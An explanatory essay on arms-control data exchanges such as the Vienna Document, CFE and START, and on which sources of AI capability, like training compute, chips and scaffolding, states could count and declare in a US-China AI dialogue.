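# What States Could Declare About Their AI: Capability, Countable Proxies and Reassurance

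## What do states tell each other about their weapons, and why is AI now on the agenda?

A confidence-building measure, or CBM, is a step that states take to reduce fear and misreading of one another, usually without limiting what they may own. Examples include telling a neighbor about a large military exercise six weeks ahead, inviting foreign officers to watch it, and setting up a telephone line between two capitals. States take these steps because a government that knows little about the army across the border tends to plan for the worst, and its preparations then frighten the other side.

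Unlike a reporting agreement, a limit commits a state to own no more than a set number of tanks or missiles. A state that has only agreed to report its tanks can double the number without breaking the agreement, as long as it reports the new figure. Governments will often agree to report a number that they would never agree to cap.

Much of this reporting takes the form of declarations, which are formal statements by one state to others about its holdings, sites, activities or policies. A data exchange is an arrangement in which states regularly send each other declarations in an agreed format. Verification means checking what a state has declared, by inspection, remote observation, records or technical means. Officials have done all this for tanks, troops and missile launchers for decades. In 2026 the United States and China began official talks on artificial intelligence, which raises the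 question of what a state could declare about its AI in such an exchange. The older exchanges are the place to start, because they show what a working declaration looks like.

### The Vienna Document

European states, the United States and Canada agreed their first confidence-building measures (CBMs) in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, but these covered only the first 250 kilometers of Soviet territory. A new conference opened in Stockholm in January 1984, and within a week NATO's sixteen members proposed a bigger package that included an exchange of information on how each army was organized and where its units were. In the Stockholm agreement of 1986, states agreed to give advance notice of exercises and accept on-site inspections as far east as the Urals. They did not agree to exchange information on their forces until the Vienna Document of 1990.

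The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a body of 57 states, describes the Vienna Document as politically binding. Governments have promised each other to follow it, but it is not a treaty and no parliament had to ratify it. The current text, the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011* (2011), has twelve chapters, the first of which covers the annual exchange of military information.

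By 15 December each year, every participating state is supposed to send all the others a description of its land and air forces in Europe and Central Asia, valid as of 1 January. The description follows the chain of command from the top down to the brigade or regiment, a body of a few thousand soldiers. For each unit the state gives:

- its name, and the formation it answers to;
- whether it is active, or exists mainly on paper until mobilization;
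- the peacetime location of its headquarters, by place name or coordinates;
- the number of people it is authorized to have in peacetime;
- how many major weapons it holds, by type: battle tanks, armored combat vehicles, artillery pieces, heavy mortars and rocket launchers, vehicles that carry anti-tank missiles, helicopters and so on.

States list the combat aircraft in their air units in the same way. They also provide technical data and photographs for each type of weapon, their plans for deploying new ones, and their defense budgets. A staff officer in Madrid can therefore look up a brigade in another country and find out where it is based and how many tanks it should have. The Swiss archives hold an early example, *Vienna Document 1990. Switzerland. Annual Exchange of Military Information* (1991), a table dated 28 March 1991 in which Switzerland, a neutral country, described its forces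 to states that included both NATO members and the Soviet Union.

Other states can check the entries. A state must accept one "evaluation visit" a year for every sixty units it reports, up to fifteen visits. A small foreign team goes to the unit's normal base, hears a briefing from the commander and looks at the people and equipment to see whether they match the entry. Each state must also accept up to three inspections a year, in which a team chooses an area and spends up to 48 hours looking for military activity that the host should have announced. From 1992 to 2012, the participating states together carried out an average of about 90 inspections and 45 evaluation visits a year.

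Other chapters deal with military activities. A state gives 42 days' notice of an exercise that involves at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, and invites observers to larger ones. The Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* explains that these rules cover naval and air forces only when they take part in certain operations connected with the land, such as an amphibious landing. One chapter limits how often a state may hold very large exercises, but the document does not limit how many tanks a state may own.

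The text is still in force, but Russia, the participant most others joined to monitor, no longer takes part. In January 2022 Russia refused a planned Latvian inspection of the Bryansk and Smolensk regions, citing the pandemic. On 11 February Ukraine used the risk-reduction chapter to ask what Russian forces were doing near its border. Russia did not answer within the 48-hour deadline and stayed away from the emergency meeting four days later. After the full-scale invasion it stopped sending its annual data. Other governments learned something from these refusals, but much less than they would have learned from inspections.

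### The other exchanges, and where they stand

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed in 1990, combined a similar exchange of information with limits on weapons. Each bloc could keep 20,000 battle tanks, 30,000 armored combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. The parties declared their holdings unit by unit each December, and inspectors counted the equipment on site. *Recent Developments in the Field of Arms Control* (Von Arx, 2012) treats the CFE Treaty, the Vienna Document and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights, as complementary parts of one web. Much of that web is now gone. The United States left Open Skies in 2020, and Russia followed in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in the CFE Treaty in 2007, stopped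 attending its consultative meetings in 2015 and withdrew in November 2023, after which the United States and its NATO allies suspended the treaty too.

Under the Global Exchange of Military Information, which OSCE states adopted in 1994, each state reports its major weapons, warships and personnel worldwide by the end of April each year. This is wider than the Vienna Document, which covers only forces inside a zone, but weaker, because there are no inspections. The exchange remains a standing commitment and gives governments official figures to compare with their own intelligence.

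The General Assembly set up the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms in 1991 and asks governments to report each year what they bought and sold the year before in seven categories, from battle tanks to missiles and their launchers. They may also report what they hold and what they bought from their own factories. Reporting is voluntary and there are no inspections, but each sale should appear in both the exporter's and the importer's reports, which provides a modest check. More than a hundred governments reported each year in the early 2000s. The register still operates, but far fewer governments were reporting by the 2020s.

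New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, had the most detailed exchange of all. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. Twice a year the two governments swapped a database of missiles, launchers, bombers and bases. Each missile and bomber had its own identifier, and when one moved, changed status or went for destruction, its owner had to notify the other side, in most cases within five days. The two sides exchanged more than 25,000 of these notices. Inspectors could check the database against what they found on site up to eighteen times a year.

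The notices mattered because a database that is accurate in March may be wrong by June. With every change on record, each side could keep a running account of the other's arsenal and know where most of it should be on any given day. This arrangement has also ended. The two governments halted inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, the United States then withheld its own data, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor agreed.

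AI has come onto the agenda at a bad time for data exchanges between states. Officials know how to run them, but the governments with the largest arsenals have mostly stopped doing so.

### Why a count was worth having

Counts of weapons never measured fighting power exactly, and negotiators' counting rules produced some odd results. The counts were still useful, mostly because of the physical nature of the weapons.

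Tanks are discrete objects, so two officers from hostile armies can count the tanks in a motor park and get the same number. They are also slow to build. A factory needs months or years to add enough tanks to matter, so a figure from 1 January is still roughly right in the autumn, and a yearly exchange is frequent enough. Tanks are expensive to buy and keep. They need crews, fuel, spare parts, sheds and training grounds, each of which leaves traces in budgets and on satellite photographs, so a state that wanted to hide an armored division would have to hide all of these too.

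Because each extra tank added a bounded amount of force, a mistake in the count led to a mistake of about the same size in the judgment of the threat. Suppose that one of the CFE blocs had hidden 200 tanks. Against a ceiling of 20,000, the other side's estimate would have been wrong by one percent, too little to change any war plan.

This is also why thin inspection could be good enough. Take a state that reports 900 units under the Vienna Document and so must accept fifteen evaluation visits a year. If it has falsified the entries for a tenth of its units, and the visitors choose at random, the chance that at least one visit lands on a false entry is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79 percent. If it has falsified only one entry in a hundred, the chance drops to 1 − 0.99¹⁵, about 14 percent. The visits would probably expose cheating on a scale that mattered and would usually miss cheating that did not.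 (They would do nothing about a unit that the state had left out of its return entirely; for that, other governments relied on area inspections, satellites and spies.)

Arms controllers could tolerate the gaps because little slipped through them. They would have been much less comfortable if one hidden tank could have become ten thousand within days.

### The vocabulary of AI

A handful of technical terms recur whenever anyone proposes to declare something about AI.

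A *model* is a trained AI system that answers questions, writes software or carries out tasks on a computer. Its *weights* distinguish it from other models. They are a file of numbers, often hundreds of billions, that the developer's computers adjust during training until the outputs are good. Anyone who has the file can copy it like any other file.

Training takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and developers do it on *accelerators*, or AI chips, which are processors built for this kind of work. The unit of arithmetic is the *FLOP*, one operation on decimal numbers. Engineers measure a training run by its total FLOP and a chip by the FLOP it can perform per second. Since chips differ a great deal in speed, analysts often convert a mixed collection into *H100-equivalents*, meaning the amount of hardware with the rated computing speed of one Nvidia H100. That chip, which came out in 2022,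 is rated at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in a number format common in training. A thousand of them running for thirty days (about 2.6 million seconds) at 40 percent of their rated speed would perform

1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP.

*Inference* means running a trained model to produce output. The same accelerators can usually handle both training and inference. How much anyone gets out of a trained model depends partly on scaffolding and elicitation. *Scaffolding* is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, second attempts and other copies of itself to work with. *Elicitation* is the effort to get the model's best performance on a task, for example by trying many versions of the instructions or giving it some extra training. Testers who put in different amounts of effort can get quite different scores from the same weights.

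Other governments want to know what a rival's AI can do, but none of the terms above measures it directly. Chips and FLOP are candidates for a *proxy*, something countable that stands in for that capability, as the number of tanks stood in for the strength of an army.

### How AI reached the agenda

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, focusing on its military uses. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing and agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*.

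The first session took place in September. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported beforehand that these would be the first official talks between the two countries devoted only to AI since Trump's return to office, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side. A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry, though, placed the dialogue within the eighth round of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, alongside tariffs and investment, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). Trade negotiators, rather than arms control diplomats, were therefore at the center of the talks.

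After those talks, held in New York on 20 September, Bessent said that it was very important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the world's two leading AI powers, as Sedensky reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). The American proposal was narrower than that. It was a mechanism for notifying the other side of AI incidents that could affect national security, not an inventory of what each side owns. Europe's governments also began with notices and added inventories later, but that took fifteen years and the end of the Cold War, so their example is weak evidence that the United States and China will do the same.

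The proposal became an agreement during Xi's state visit to Washington that week. The two governments set up a regular dialogue, with the next round due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, which ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) lists separately. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports the AI part in a few sentences, and the official texts contain little more.

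The texts differ in one respect, the name they give the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence", or SI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's statement that both sides had agreed to use the new name. But in the two official versions reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), the White House writes of an "SI Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council of an "AI Dialogue". The difference is small, and nobody seems to have been confused by it. Still, a data exchange depends on both sides using the same terms, and these two have not settled on a name for the subject.

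The incident channel is vague in more serious ways. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In the Vienna Document, by contrast, states agreed to an exact threshold, with notice required for at least 250 tanks.

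Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue's purpose in a speech in New York on 10 November. He wanted it to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", which is close to a textbook definition of a CBM. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same article reports that when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. That reluctance could make it harder to go further, since a government that thinks it is ahead may see little benefit in revealing the size of its lead to the other side.

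Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

As of early December 2026, neither government had announced any agreement to exchange data on its AI holdings, such as how many accelerators it has, where its largest data centers are, how much computing power went into its strongest models or how those models score on tests of dangerous abilities. The best practices that Bessent mentioned are methods of testing, which the two governments can compare without disclosing any results. At that time, no public report had confirmed that the November round of the dialogue had taken place.

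## Did counts of weapons ever measure military capability?

A count of chips or data centers would not show what a country's AI can do, but counts of weapons and soldiers were often poor measures of military capability too. In the 1970s the United States more than quadrupled the warheads on its missiles without adding launchers. Diplomats in Vienna spent more than a decade arguing about how many soldiers there were in central Europe. Even an accurate count of soldiers is a weak guide to who wins a war.

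### Launchers and warheads

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I Interim Agreement, which froze their missile launchers (silos and submarine tubes) for five years. According to NTI's *SALT I*, neither side could start building new silos for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. The United States could have up to 710 launchers on submarines and the Soviet Union up to 950, if they retired older launchers to make room.

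Warheads do the damage, but the SALT I negotiators counted launchers because satellites could photograph them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) explains that satellites, rather than inspectors, checked compliance. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide anything from them. A satellite can photograph a new silo or a submarine in a shipyard, but it cannot show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone.

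This mattered because American engineers had developed the MIRV ("multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle"), which lets one missile carry several warheads and release them one after another toward different targets. The Interim Agreement let both sides modernize their missiles and did not limit warheads. *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, a State Department history, records that the United States had 1,054 land-based missiles and 656 submarine missiles in 1967 and had added none since, but was fitting them with MIRVs.

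By 1978, 550 of the land-based missiles were Minuteman IIIs with three warheads each, and the other 504 had one each. On the submarines, 496 tubes held Poseidon missiles with about ten warheads each. The remaining 160 held older missiles that could each attack only one target, and so count here as one. The total was

504 + (550 × 3) + (496 × 10) + 160 ≈ 7,300 warheads,

on the same 1,710 launchers that would have carried 1,710 warheads at one apiece.

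Washington accepted a lower launcher count because it knew that the count understated American strength. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), from the month of the signing, defends the freeze on the ground that more Soviet launchers might soon have threatened the American lead in weapons.

The lead was temporary, since the Soviet Union soon had its own MIRVs and larger missiles to carry them. The negotiators had tried to limit missile size indirectly by agreeing that neither side would enlarge its silos by more than 10 to 15 percent. They could not agree on what counted as a "heavy" missile, so the American delegation issued its own definition, which did not bind Moscow. A few years later the Soviet Union began putting a new missile, the SS-19, into silos that had held the older SS-11. The SS-19 could lift roughly three times the payload and carried six warheads, but a satellite photograph would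 still show one silo.

#### Counting by type

In 1974 the two governments agreed on the outline of a second treaty. Each would have 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, of which 1,320 could have MIRVs, according to a history of the talks from the Aerospace Corporation (2021). They then had to decide how to tell a missile with MIRVs from one without, and a paper of November 1975 in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library still lists this among the unresolved issues. The SALT II treaty of 1979 settled it by counting types. Once a side had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them. A new missile needs flight tests, and the other side could follow those from a distance. (The US Senate never ratified the treaty, but both governments largely kept to its limits for several years.)

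START, the treaty of 1991, went further and assigned each missile type a number of warheads. A Soviet SS-18 counted as ten and an American Minuteman III as three. START counted missiles and bombers "associated with" a certain number of warheads rather than counting the warheads directly, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains. A hundred SS-18s therefore used up 1,000 of the 6,000 warheads each side was allowed, however many they actually carried. Inspectors could look inside a missile to confirm that it held no more than its assigned number. The treaty also limited the total throw-weight of each side's missiles to 3,600 metric tons, according to the text in the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty*. Throw-weight is the payload a missile can send toward its targets, so this limit covered the kind of growth that the SS-19 had shown to be possible.

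New START replaced the assigned warhead numbers with actual counts. The treaty text that NTI reproduces defines the number of warheads as the number of reentry vehicles mounted on deployed missiles. The reliability of such a rule depends on inspections. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors picked one missile, and the hosts opened it and let them count the warheads, which were covered to conceal their design.

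Bombers were an exception, because New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although a B-52 can carry as many as 20 nuclear cruise missiles. Fifty fully loaded B-52s would carry 1,000 weapons but count as 50. The 950 uncounted weapons equal 61 percent of the treaty's limit of 1,550.

Both governments knew this when they signed, and the convention, though crude, was the same for both. Neither normally kept nuclear weapons aboard its bombers, so an accurate count would have meant sending inspectors into the storage bunkers. Bombers also take hours to arrive, which makes them less useful than missiles for a surprise attack.

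New START's effects were hard to describe. A State Department fact sheet, *Central Warhead and Delivery Vehicle Limits of the New START Treaty*, puts the new warhead limit 74 percent below START's and 30 percent below that of the 2002 Moscow Treaty. The Moscow Treaty had set a range, and the 30 percent is measured from its upper end. New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement*, a critical analysis, measures from the lower end and gets a cut of less than nine percent. It adds that, because of the bomber rule, the treaty might not require either side to remove any warheads from service.

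### How many soldiers?

The negotiators of SALT and START at least agreed on how many launchers there were, but NATO and the Warsaw Pact never agreed on a count of soldiers. Their talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) opened in Vienna in October 1973 and closed in February 1989 without a treaty. NATO wanted both alliances to reduce to a common ceiling of about 700,000 ground troops in an area covering the two Germanies, Poland, Czechoslovakia and the Low Countries.

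According to Brady (1981), in *Negotiating European Security*, NATO estimated in November 1973 that the Warsaw Pact had 925,000 ground troops in the area, against 777,000 NATO troops. The Pact published no figure until June 1976, when it reported 805,000. NATO raised its estimate that December, and its count of Pact troops then exceeded the Pact's own by more than 150,000.

| | By NATO's estimate | By the Pact's own figure |
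|---|---|---|
| Pact ground troops, 1976 | about 960,000 | 805,000 |
| Common ceiling | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Cut the Pact would have to make | more than 260,000 | 105,000 |

NATO would have had to cut about 91,000 men, from roughly 791,000. By the Pact's figure the two alliances were already nearly equal, while by NATO's the Pact was ahead by well over 150,000 men, so the two sides disagreed about almost all of the imbalance that the talks were supposed to remove. NATO cited the Pact's lead as its reason for demanding larger cuts from the East, according to The Press' *Vienna talks on troop levels adjourned* (1976).

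NATO and the Warsaw Pact could not simply have signed the treaty and argued about the numbers later. If the Pact had withdrawn 105,000 men and declared that it had reached the ceiling, NATO's analysts would still have counted about 855,000. NATO would then have had to either accuse the Pact immediately of breaking the treaty or stop believing its own intelligence.

The Pact originally proposed that both sides cut their troops by the same share, about 17 percent, which did not require them to agree on totals. But on NATO's 1976 figures, such a cut would have left the Pact with about 797,000 troops and NATO with 657,000, so most of the gap would have remained.

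Part of the disagreement probably came from definitions. As Brady explains, NATO counted everyone in an army uniform, and the Pact counted everyone who did a job that normally belongs to ground forces. These rules produce different totals wherever soldiers do civilian work or civilians do military work. NATO asked for figures division by division to find out where the two counts differed. The Pact replied that this was a way to extract information about how its forces were organized. When both sides updated their data in 1980, the gap was still about 150,000.

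Observation could not settle how many troops there were. In *MBFR Options*, a secret paper for the White House, Hill (1983) reported that American intelligence had no direct means of counting men. Analysts worked out which units existed and then estimated how full they were. They had low confidence that they could promptly detect a violation of up to several tens of thousands of men, and inspections would have helped only a little. A CIA history of the period adds that even high-resolution satellite pictures did not provide the kind of evidence the talks required. NATO governments also disagreed with one another. One American delegation had instructions, now in the CIA's public archive, to record a formal reservation if an allied conference voted for totals much higher than those it had accepted in June.

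Yet the same White House paper expressed high confidence that the West would promptly notice any change in the structure of Pact forces that was large enough to threaten NATO. Large combat formations were hard to hide. The greatest uncertainty concerned non-combat units, such as supply and repair troops, which made up about a quarter of the Pact's ground forces. The treaty therefore required a more exact count than NATO needed for its security.

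Political aims were an obstacle as well as definitions. Christoph Bluth concludes from East German archives that the Eastern side used the talks to protect its military advantages while restraining West Germany's army. A government in no hurry to reach an agreement can use a disagreement about data to delay one, and each side accused the other of doing this.

The politics changed under Mikhail Gorbachev. In July 1988 the Soviet defense minister, Dmitry Yazov, told his Warsaw Pact colleagues that they had to publish exact figures, because NATO already knew them to within about 10,000 men and 1,000 tanks. The minutes, in the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *Summary of Discussion among Defense Ministers at the Political Consultative Committee Meeting* (1988), also record his complaint that the counts left out quality. The Pact had some 30,000 more tanks, he said, but NATO's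 were better, and "the Americans put quantity first."

The Pact published its data in January 1989, and the two sets of numbers still did not match. The Pact put its own strength at 3.6 million troops and NATO's at 3.7 million, while NATO had counted 3.1 million for the Pact and 2.2 million for itself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data*. The main reason was that the Pact had included navies and air forces. NATO's own tanks were no easier to agree on:

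- NATO reported 16,424 of them.
- The International Institute for Strategic Studies in London counted 22,200, a figure that appears in the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority*.
- The Warsaw Pact counted 30,690, as a chart in Air & Space Forces Magazine shows.

One difficulty was whether to count tanks in storage. So even tanks can be counted only after people agree on what a tank is and which ones are in service.

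This time the differences did not stop the talks. American officials called the Pact's figures "in the right ballpark", according to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks*. The negotiations that led to the CFE Treaty opened that March, dealt with heavy weapons instead of soldiers, and took only 20 months. Gorbachev's willingness to make lopsided cuts surely did more to produce the treaty than the switch from counting soldiers to counting weapons. But an inspector can check a tank against a list, which is simpler than anything MBFR ever had.

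### Do bigger armies win?

Suppose that both sides had agreed on every number. It would still be an open question how much the numbers said about fighting power.

In his 2004 book *Military Power*, the American political scientist Stephen Biddle tested whether counts of weapons measure military capability. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), he argued that research on victory and defeat rested on a "weak foundation" of evidence and sorted the existing theories into three groups. The first explains victory by greater numbers and resources, the second by better technology, and the third by "force employment", the methods an army uses in battle.

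Biddle took the usual measures of national strength, including economic output, population, number of troops and military spending, and compared them with the results of twentieth-century wars. None of them picked the winner much more reliably than a coin toss. (When he measured success by the ground that attackers gained, the results were mixed.)

He also examined battles whose outcomes could not have been predicted from counts of troops and weapons. In March 1918 the German army had only a slight advantage in troops on the Western Front as a whole, but its attack near Saint-Quentin advanced about 40 miles, farther than any attack on that front since 1914. In July 1944 the British attacked a much smaller German force near Caen with three armored divisions, heavy bombers and more than a thousand tanks. They advanced about seven miles and lost several hundred tanks.

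Finally, Biddle used a military computer simulation of a 1991 tank battle in Iraq. When he corrected the Iraqi side's tactical mistakes, such as poorly dug positions and a lack of lookouts, American losses rose sharply, even though neither side's weapons had changed.

Biddle argues that modern firepower destroys troops in the open, so an army has to know how to use cover, spread out, move in small groups and keep reserves. Greater numbers do little for an army that cannot do this, because its troops do not survive long enough to use the advantage. If both armies can do it, numbers may decide the result. According to a review of the book, *Military Power* (2005), he gives force employment, meaning how an army uses its forces, as big a role as the size of the forces and their technology.

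Other studies support the same conclusion. *The Poverty of Statistics* (Ludvík 2015) examined nine wars between great powers over 160 years. The state with the larger peacetime army won four of them, and the state with the higher military spending won six. With only nine wars, coin flips would pick six or more winners about a quarter of the time, so the result for spending is compatible with no relationship or with a fairly strong one. According to the Wilson Quarterly (2010), a larger study by Michael Beckley of 381 battles since 1900 found that income per person was the best single predictor of the winner. Income is a material factor, but it is closer to a measure of quality than of quantity.

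Defenders of force ratios have a good reply. Trevor Dupuy, a US Army colonel who spent decades compiling data on past battles, agreed that raw numbers mislead and argued that corrected ones do not. His formula for the combat power of a force was

P = S × V × Q.

S is the strength of the force, with its weapons weighted by firepower. V adjusts for circumstances such as terrain, surprise and whether the force is attacking or defending. Q is the quality of the troops. Dupuy estimated that German soldiers in the Second World War were about 20 percent more effective than British and American ones, so a force of 100,000 Germans would count as 120,000. He maintained that the side that was stronger after corrections like these usually won.

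The two world wars help his case. In each, the side that fielded more men and equipment eventually won, after years in which neither side had a lasting advantage in skill.

The coin-toss finding probably understates the value of a count, because it covers only wars that were fought. Governments usually avoid wars they expect to lose badly, so the wars that happen are disproportionately ones in which the numbers were close or the smaller side had some compensating advantage. Numbers could therefore matter a great deal for who dares to attack whom and still predict little about who wins the wars that happen.

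The weak point in Dupuy's method is Q, which he estimated from the results of earlier battles. Nobody knows Q before a war, and military planners have no standard substitute. The Dupuy Institute, which continues his work, complains that American planning guidance calls the estimate of combat power "largely subjective" and gives no rule for converting a force ratio into combat power. A declaration of tanks and troops gives the reader most of S, but the reader has to guess the rest.

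### What an imperfect count needs

A government reads its neighbor's declaration mainly to learn whether the neighbor could do it serious harm before the next declaration, rather than to predict who would win a war. An upper limit on the neighbor's force is enough for this, and it is much easier to get than an accurate measure. If a state has N items and each can deliver at most c units of force, the total is at most N × c, however skilled its commanders are.

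A count of launchers measures the size of an arsenal only if the number of warheads per launcher is known. SALT I fixed the number of launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, so a thousand launchers could mean 1,000 warheads or, with ten on each missile, 10,000. START assigned each type of missile a number of warheads and let inspectors check that no missile carried more. The limit on throw-weight then restricted how far that number could rise in future designs.

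The ceiling also has to rise slowly compared with the time between declarations. MIRVs were a large but gradual change. The United States first put them on land-based missiles in 1970 and was still converting submarines in the second half of the decade, and every new type of missile went through flight tests first. A yearly exchange of warhead numbers could have tracked this change, but a five-year freeze on launchers could not.

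The two sides also need an agreed rule for converting the items they count into the military capability they fear. The MBFR talks lacked even a shared rule for who counted as a soldier. The nuclear treaties had elaborate rules, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran later needed one for centrifuges of different speeds. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, observe that simple rules are usually easier to keep. They add that the American and Soviet treaties could use complicated ones because only two governments had to agree and the limits applied in peacetime.

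A counting rule does not have to be accurate. New START's warhead count for a bomber could be wrong by a factor of 20. Both governments could accept this because they knew how many bombers the other side had, roughly how many warheads each could carry, and that the count would always be too low.

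## What decides what an AI system can do, and which parts can be counted?

In November 2026 OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored either 100 percent or 70.3 percent on a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-3, depending only on the software that connected it to the test. The model's weights were the same both times. An inspector who had recorded the model, the chips that trained it and the length of the training run would have had identical records for both results.

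The test is a set of simple video games. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, doesn't tell players the rules or the goal, so they have to discover both by trying things. People can solve all the games. An AI's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with a typical person.

ARC Prize reports results on two setups. The standard one is a minimal interface, the same for every company's model, that lets the model carry forward the notes it writes. The other, the "provider adapter", uses the memory features that the model's developer built for it. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives both scores for OpenAI's Astra and also reports a gap for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5 percent with an adapter and 49.8 percent without.

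The choice of setup also changes which model scores higher, so a government trying to learn which company has the better model could get opposite answers. On the standard setup, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads Astra by 81.2 percent to 70.3. ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model (apparently the higher one), has Astra ahead by 100 percent to 97.72.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained how such a gap arises. The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The next turn's input included a list of past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI switched on one setting that keeps the reasoning and another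 that summarizes old material instead of deleting it. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then went from 13.3 to 38.3 percent on the public games while producing about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize answered that a standardized setup keeps comparisons between companies fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is a good reason for a benchmark organizer to use one, but a rival government would care more about the higher score, because nobody would put a model to serious use with its memory switched off.

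The model itself also matters. On the standard setup, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8 percent in July to 62.7 percent in early September, when GPT-6 Astra replaced GPT-5.6 Sol. Several things besides software determine what an AI system can do, and some are much easier for an outsider to see than others.

| Source of capability | Physical? | What an outsider might see | How fast it can change |
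|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Buildings, power lines, chip orders | Months to years |
| Data | Only as files | Web crawling, licensing deals | Weeks to months |
| Algorithms | No | Published papers, departing staff | As soon as someone has a better idea |
| Later training | Partly, since it runs on chips | Little, because it looks like other work on the same chips | Days to weeks |
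| Scaffolding | No | Nothing, unless the developer publishes it | Hours to days |
| Elicitation | No | Nothing | Minutes to weeks |
| Compute at the time of use | Yes | Power use, but not its purpose | Minutes, up to the limit of the installed chips |

### Training compute, data and algorithms

Training compute is the easiest of these to count. By the earlier arithmetic for a thousand H100s, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy 100,000 H100s for thirty days. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone would need up to 70 megawatts, about as much as 55,000 American homes use. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) calls a large run "a reasonably visible industrial event". Such a run needs chips, power and coordination, and can produce evidence before the model is finished.

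More compute reliably makes models better, but with steeply diminishing returns. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured a model's "loss", which is how badly it predicts the next piece of text, and found that

loss ∝ C^(−0.05),

where C is the training compute and the developer has chosen the model's size well. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11 percent. That sounds small, but many useful abilities have appeared along the way as the loss fell. Developers have paid for the improvement by building at a remarkable pace. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute in the largest training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year.

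The same compute can produce quite different models, however. The FLOP in a training run is roughly

6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the numbers in the weights and tokens are the short chunks of text the model learns from. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind compared two models:

- Gopher had 280 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, which comes to 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP.
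- Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on a broad exam of academic subjects, while Gopher scored 60 percent. The two models used nearly the same amount of training compute, and Chinchilla's file was smaller. The only change was the balance between model size and the amount of training data, an idea that can be stated in one sentence.

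*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that ideas like this together halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 percent interval of five to fourteen months. That means the compute needed for the same result falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3. At the central rate, matching the 10²⁶ FLOP run three years later would take about 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 4,400 H100s running for a month and drawing about three megawatts, which would be much easier to hide inside an ordinary commercial data center.

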